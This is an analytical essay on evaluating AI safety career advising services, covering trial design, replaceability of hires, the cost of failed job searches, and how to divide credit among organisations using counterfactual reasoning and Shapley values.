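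The services also choose their advisees differently. Animal Advocacy Careers suspected, partly from its own data, that calls were most useful to people who were already keen to help animals but didn't yet know effective altruism well. This fits 80,000 Hours' finding that it had overestimated its influence on people with existing ties to the community. If the pattern holds in AI safety, a service that prefers applicants who already know the field may be choosing people whose careers it is less likely to redirect. Choosing them might still be right, because slightly speeding up an exceptional researcher's career could be worth more than completely redirecting someone else's.

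A larger trial looks feasible for the biggest service, 80,000 Hours. A trial needs about 290 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who find a new role. 80,000 Hours held more than twice that many calls in 2024 and turned away most applicants. It could pick 580 people whom its advisors found about equally promising and offer calls to half of them at random. The result would apply only to applicants near the borderline, because advisors would refuse to randomize the outstanding ones. If most of a service's value comes from one advisee in a hundred, each arm would contain about three such people, and the trial could easily miss the effect that matters most.

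## Replaceable hires and shared credit

Suppose 80,000 Hours ran such a trial, and ten more people took AI safety jobs in the invited group than in the control group. The calls would have changed about ten careers, but the field might not have gained ten people, because other applicants would otherwise have taken some of the jobs. Other organisations may also have been just as necessary to the moves, so 80,000 Hours could overstate its impact by claiming full credit for all ten.

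### The next-best candidate

A commenter raised this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum after 80,000 Hours reviewed its work in 2017. The announcement, *80,000 Hours annual review released*, reported ten plan changes with a score of 100 and one with a score of 1,000. These made up about 2,000 of the year's roughly 2,400 points. 80,000 Hours thought a score of 100 was worth over $1 million in donations. Some of the most valued changes had led people to jobs at effective altruism organisations. The commenter noted that these employers recruit competitively and would otherwise have hired someone else for similar work. On that reasoning, the estimate should count only the advisee's margin over the next-best candidate.

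80,000 Hours replied that it subtracts the value of what the person would have done otherwise, and allows for the possibility that others in the community might soon have prompted the same career change. Since a better job can make someone's work two to ten times as valuable, subtracting the value of the old path lowers the estimate by only 10–50%. It added that effective altruism organisations were so short of talent that extra staff were very valuable even if someone else could have filled the post.

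The 10–50% deduction doesn't answer the objection. It covers the advisee's alternative job, whereas the commenter was asking about the employer's alternative candidate.

The claim about scarce talent is more relevant, but the evidence for it is weak. 80,000 Hours cited its 2017 survey, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, in which leaders at 17 organisations estimated how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire had been unavailable for three years. The median was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one. In principle these answers account for replaceability, because a leader who could easily find someone as good would ask for little. But 80,000 Hours warned that employers would pay little extra for a marginally better candidate, and that the figures overstated the value of new hires, who still needed vetting and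 training. After a similar survey in 2018, 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* said that mistakes had probably inflated the figures and advised against relying on them in career decisions.

A hire can still be much better than the runner-up. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, one candidate produces $150,000 of value a year and another $110,000, and each takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. After that cost, the first adds $50,000, five times the second's $10,000, so the employer gains $40,000 by hiring the first. A service that claimed $50,000 for placing that person would be close, but one that claimed $150,000 would claim almost four times the actual gain.

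The commenter was not persuaded by the reply, and recalled that 80,000 Hours had once taught that replaceability often left people with negligible impact. The organisation retreated from this view in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and apologised for possibly discouraging people from good jobs. It said that employers sometimes can't find anyone else at the same salary, and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. The commenter argued that 80,000 Hours could not drop the discount for replaceability from the model just because it was uncertain.

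### What the displaced candidate does

The discount also depends on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose an advisee leaves work worth 10 units a year for an AI safety job where they produce 100. The runner-up would have produced 80 in that job. The net gain is 100 − 10 − 80 = 10 units a year, plus whatever the runner-up produces elsewhere.

| What the runner-up does instead | Value of that work | Net gain |
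|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful to the field | 0 | 10 |
| Stays in an ordinary job and donates | 30 | 40 |
| Takes an equally useful job that would have stayed empty | 80 | 90 |

Subtracting only the advisee's old job, as 80,000 Hours described, gives 90. That is correct only in the last row.

The runner-up for a job often takes another job that would have gone to a third person. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* describes a software developer who is turned down by one charity and joins a second, displacing a weaker developer, who joins a third. Each charity gets a somewhat better employee. But if the number of posts is fixed, the last person in the chain is left without one, and the field gains roughly the difference between what the advisee and that person would contribute.

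In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd defended a fairly small discount for replaceability. He thought the top candidate might have twice the impact of the next, in which case replaceability would at worst halve the hire's impact. He added that the displaced candidate could do other useful work. When the interviewer suggested there might be no good roles left, Todd agreed that the hire would then be more replaceable, but said the displaced candidate could still donate.

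Junior AI safety research may now be close to that situation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, but that 2,000–2,500 people should still graduate from such programmes in 2026. More senior staff seem harder to replace. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. So a single discount for every placement would probably be too low for junior researchers and too high for experienced leaders.

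A runner-up who finds other useful work may still not help AI safety. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a competitive job may mostly advance the priorities of the people they displace. If the runner-up works on animal welfare instead, a donor who cares only about AI should still use the first row of the table.

### People who try and fail

An analyst writing on the same forum in 2025 argued that advice to pivot into AI safety is probably miscalibrated, because the people giving it lack the data to tell whether they are encouraging too many attempts. The analyst's example is Alice, a senior software engineer who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to spend six months looking for AI safety work. The search is worthwhile for her if the expected gain from her applications exceeds the income and donations she gives up while looking.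 If she values direct work highly enough, trying can be rational even though she will probably fail.

Because the number of posts each year is limited, another applicant helps the field only by being better than someone who would otherwise have been hired. This becomes less likely as the pool grows, but each failed job search still costs the field the donations that the applicant would otherwise have made. The pool is the best size when the expected gain from one more applicant equals the cost of one more failed search.

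With the analyst's invented inputs, it would be best for the field if people stopped entering once another applicant added less than $18,000 of impact, but one more attempt costs Alice only $690. In one version of the model, the best pool for the field has about 11,600 applicants, but people have reason to keep joining until there are over 178,000. These figures show how far individual incentives could diverge from the field's interests, but they are not forecasts.

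The result depends heavily on how talent is distributed. Suppose 100 people apply for one post and the employer can identify the best. If their potential impact follows an exponential distribution, in which extreme values are rare, the best applicant has on average about 5.2 times the mean impact and the runner-up 4.2 times. The hire's margin over the runner-up is then only 19% of the hire's apparent impact. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which has a much heavier tail, the best applicant's expected impact is twice the runner-up's however many people apply, so the margin is half. Todd's guess fits the second case. Nobody has measured which distribution is closer to the truth in AI safety. In either case, the margin will be smaller if employers can't reliably identify the best applicant.

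The analyst therefore asked for data on success rates and the spread of candidate quality. Advising services could collect data on success rates by asking everyone they advise whether they applied for jobs, for how long, and what they gave up. Employers know more about the spread of candidate quality, since they see the applicants they reject.

The model leaves out people who start new organisations, and it matters less for young people, who give up less by trying. One reader, who donated to animal charities and was considering AI safety work, noted that the model doesn't handle a move between causes. The analyst accepted that expressing everything in dollars hid subjective judgements about value. The model also leaves out the time employers spend reading more applications. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* described a heavy workload for both employers and applicants, and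 thought applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours on a single job opening.

Responding to a similar complaint about scarce jobs, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board said that many applicants with excellent credentials still lack the context or skills a role needs. This suggests that hires may be less replaceable than the number of applicants implies. The manager also said that organisations often can't manage more staff even when the problem needs more people. This strengthens the analyst's case, because recruiting more applicants can't help much if employers can't absorb them.

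A count of transitions omits these losses. Suppose a service encourages 100 people to leave their jobs and look for AI safety work. Twenty succeed, and the other 80 each give $10,000 less to charity than they otherwise would have. That is $800,000 in lost donations, or $40,000 per successful move, excluding lost wages and the service's own budget. The sum should include only attempts that the advice caused, because some people would have resigned anyway. An adviser who persuades someone poorly suited to the work to apply for a few jobs before resigning may prevent a loss, but the count won't reflect that.

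### When several organisations claim the same person

If a course, an adviser and a fellowship were each necessary for one person's move into AI safety, each has a counterfactual impact of one career. Adding these impacts gives three careers, even though only one person moved.

Each claim is correct, but *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains that adding them is a mistake, because each compares the actual world with a different alternative, such as one without the course or one without the adviser. To find what the three achieved together, an evaluator has to compare the actual world with one where all three are absent, and the difference is one career.

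Adding up the impact that each organisation claims can make a wasteful set of programmes look efficient. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) describes a hypothetical case in which four organisations each spend $500 on the same donor, who then gives $1,000. Each reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Counterfactual claims can also add up to less than the advisers' combined impact. Suppose a person spoke to two advisers, and either one alone would have prompted the move. Each adviser has zero counterfactual impact, because the other would have prompted the move anyway, but the person would not have moved if they had spoken to neither.

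In the comments on Joey's post, a representative of 80,000 Hours said the organisation rarely claims more than 30% of the credit for a plan change. It usually assumes that the person would have made the same move six months to four years later, and it sometimes includes other groups' costs. These practices make large overcounts less likely, but four organisations that each claimed 30% would still claim 120% in total. Another commenter had asked policy organisations how much credit they deserved and found answers such as "40%" hard to interpret. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better.

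Organisations can also agree in advance on a rule for claiming credit. To avoid double counting, Giving What We Can (GWWC) has set a standard $10,000 that it and its partners attribute to themselves for causing a new 10% pledge. A rule for careers would be harder to set because the value of a career varies much more than the value of a pledge, and the organisations that contributed may not know about one another.

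### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit among parties so that their shares always add up to the total. A party's share is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

- **Three necessary parties.** There are six possible orders. The move happens only when the last party joins, and each party is last in two of the six, so each gets one third.
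- **Two advisers, either sufficient.** There are two possible orders. The first adviser to join adds the whole move and the second adds nothing, so each gets one half.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that organisations should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one example, each of twenty people can either join a project worth 100 units that needs all of them or do a solo project worth 10. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 if they join and 10 if they work alone, so people who maximise counterfactual impact all join and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is only 5, so people who maximise Shapley value work alone and produce 200. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* also favours Shapley values where organisations cooperate.

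Shares of credit can mislead a funder who uses them to choose the next grant. A critic in the discussion of *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* imagined a project that needs one last contribution of $2 to produce $1 billion of benefit. If the contributor's share of the credit is a billionth, the contribution is worth $1 and seems a bad buy, but without it the whole $1 billion is lost. Supporters of shared credit reply that contributions already made should count as fixed. The last contributor is then the only party left, and their Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact. But funders deal with each other repeatedly and adjust to one another's grants, so it is often unclear whose decisions are fixed.

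Shapley values can also credit a service for supplying applicants an employer doesn't need. If an employer has one post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants, the employer gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33. If a fourth equally good applicant applies, the total is still 100, but the employer gets 80 and each applicant, including the new one, gets 5. Shares also depend on how an evaluator groups the parties. If the evaluator counts the course in the earlier example as two necessary organisations, a teaching team and a host, the adviser's share falls from a third to a quarter, though the adviser did nothing differently.

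A funder deciding on one grant does better to ask what that grant would change. Another comment on Joey's post describes one group that spends $6 on research and a second that spends $6 promoting it, together raising $10. If the research will happen anyway, funding the promotion turns $6 into $10. If each depends on the other, a donor who pays for both spends $12 to raise $10. A large funder such as Coefficient Giving, which supports both career advising and fellowships, can examine the combined cost and result of its grants without dividing the credit.

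### What the role is worth

All these adjustments assume that the work is good. A researcher at a global health grantmaker challenged this in a discussion of DIPYs, 80,000 Hours' estimates of the career value it has caused. The researcher thought the adjustment for a role's impact was probably the largest source of uncertainty, since the value of different causes can vary by many orders of magnitude. A donor who doubts that AGI is coming may think the work achieves little, and one who thinks that bringing people into AI increases the danger may give it a negative value.

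In the invented example, a researcher's career produced 3 DIPYs for 80,000 Hours when evaluators rated the work at 1.5 times their benchmark. The same career would be worth zero DIPYs if they rated the work at zero, and −1 if they rated it at −0.5. When the rating is negative, stronger evidence that the service caused the move lowers the estimate, because the service is then responsible for more of the harm. The rating could be negative for some of 80,000 Hours' most valued placements, as its 2018 example of a typical score of 100 was a strategy researcher at OpenAI.

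Someone who had designed Animal Advocacy Careers' evaluation system replied that the system had the same problem, but that such ratings still help a service make its own decisions. The critic agreed with the approach in principle and recommended modelling the value of each cause in much more detail. For outside donors, a service could also publish how many additional years it expects people to work in each type of role, without applying its own ratings. A donor who values governance research but distrusts jobs at AI companies could then count the research years and subtract the years at AI companies.
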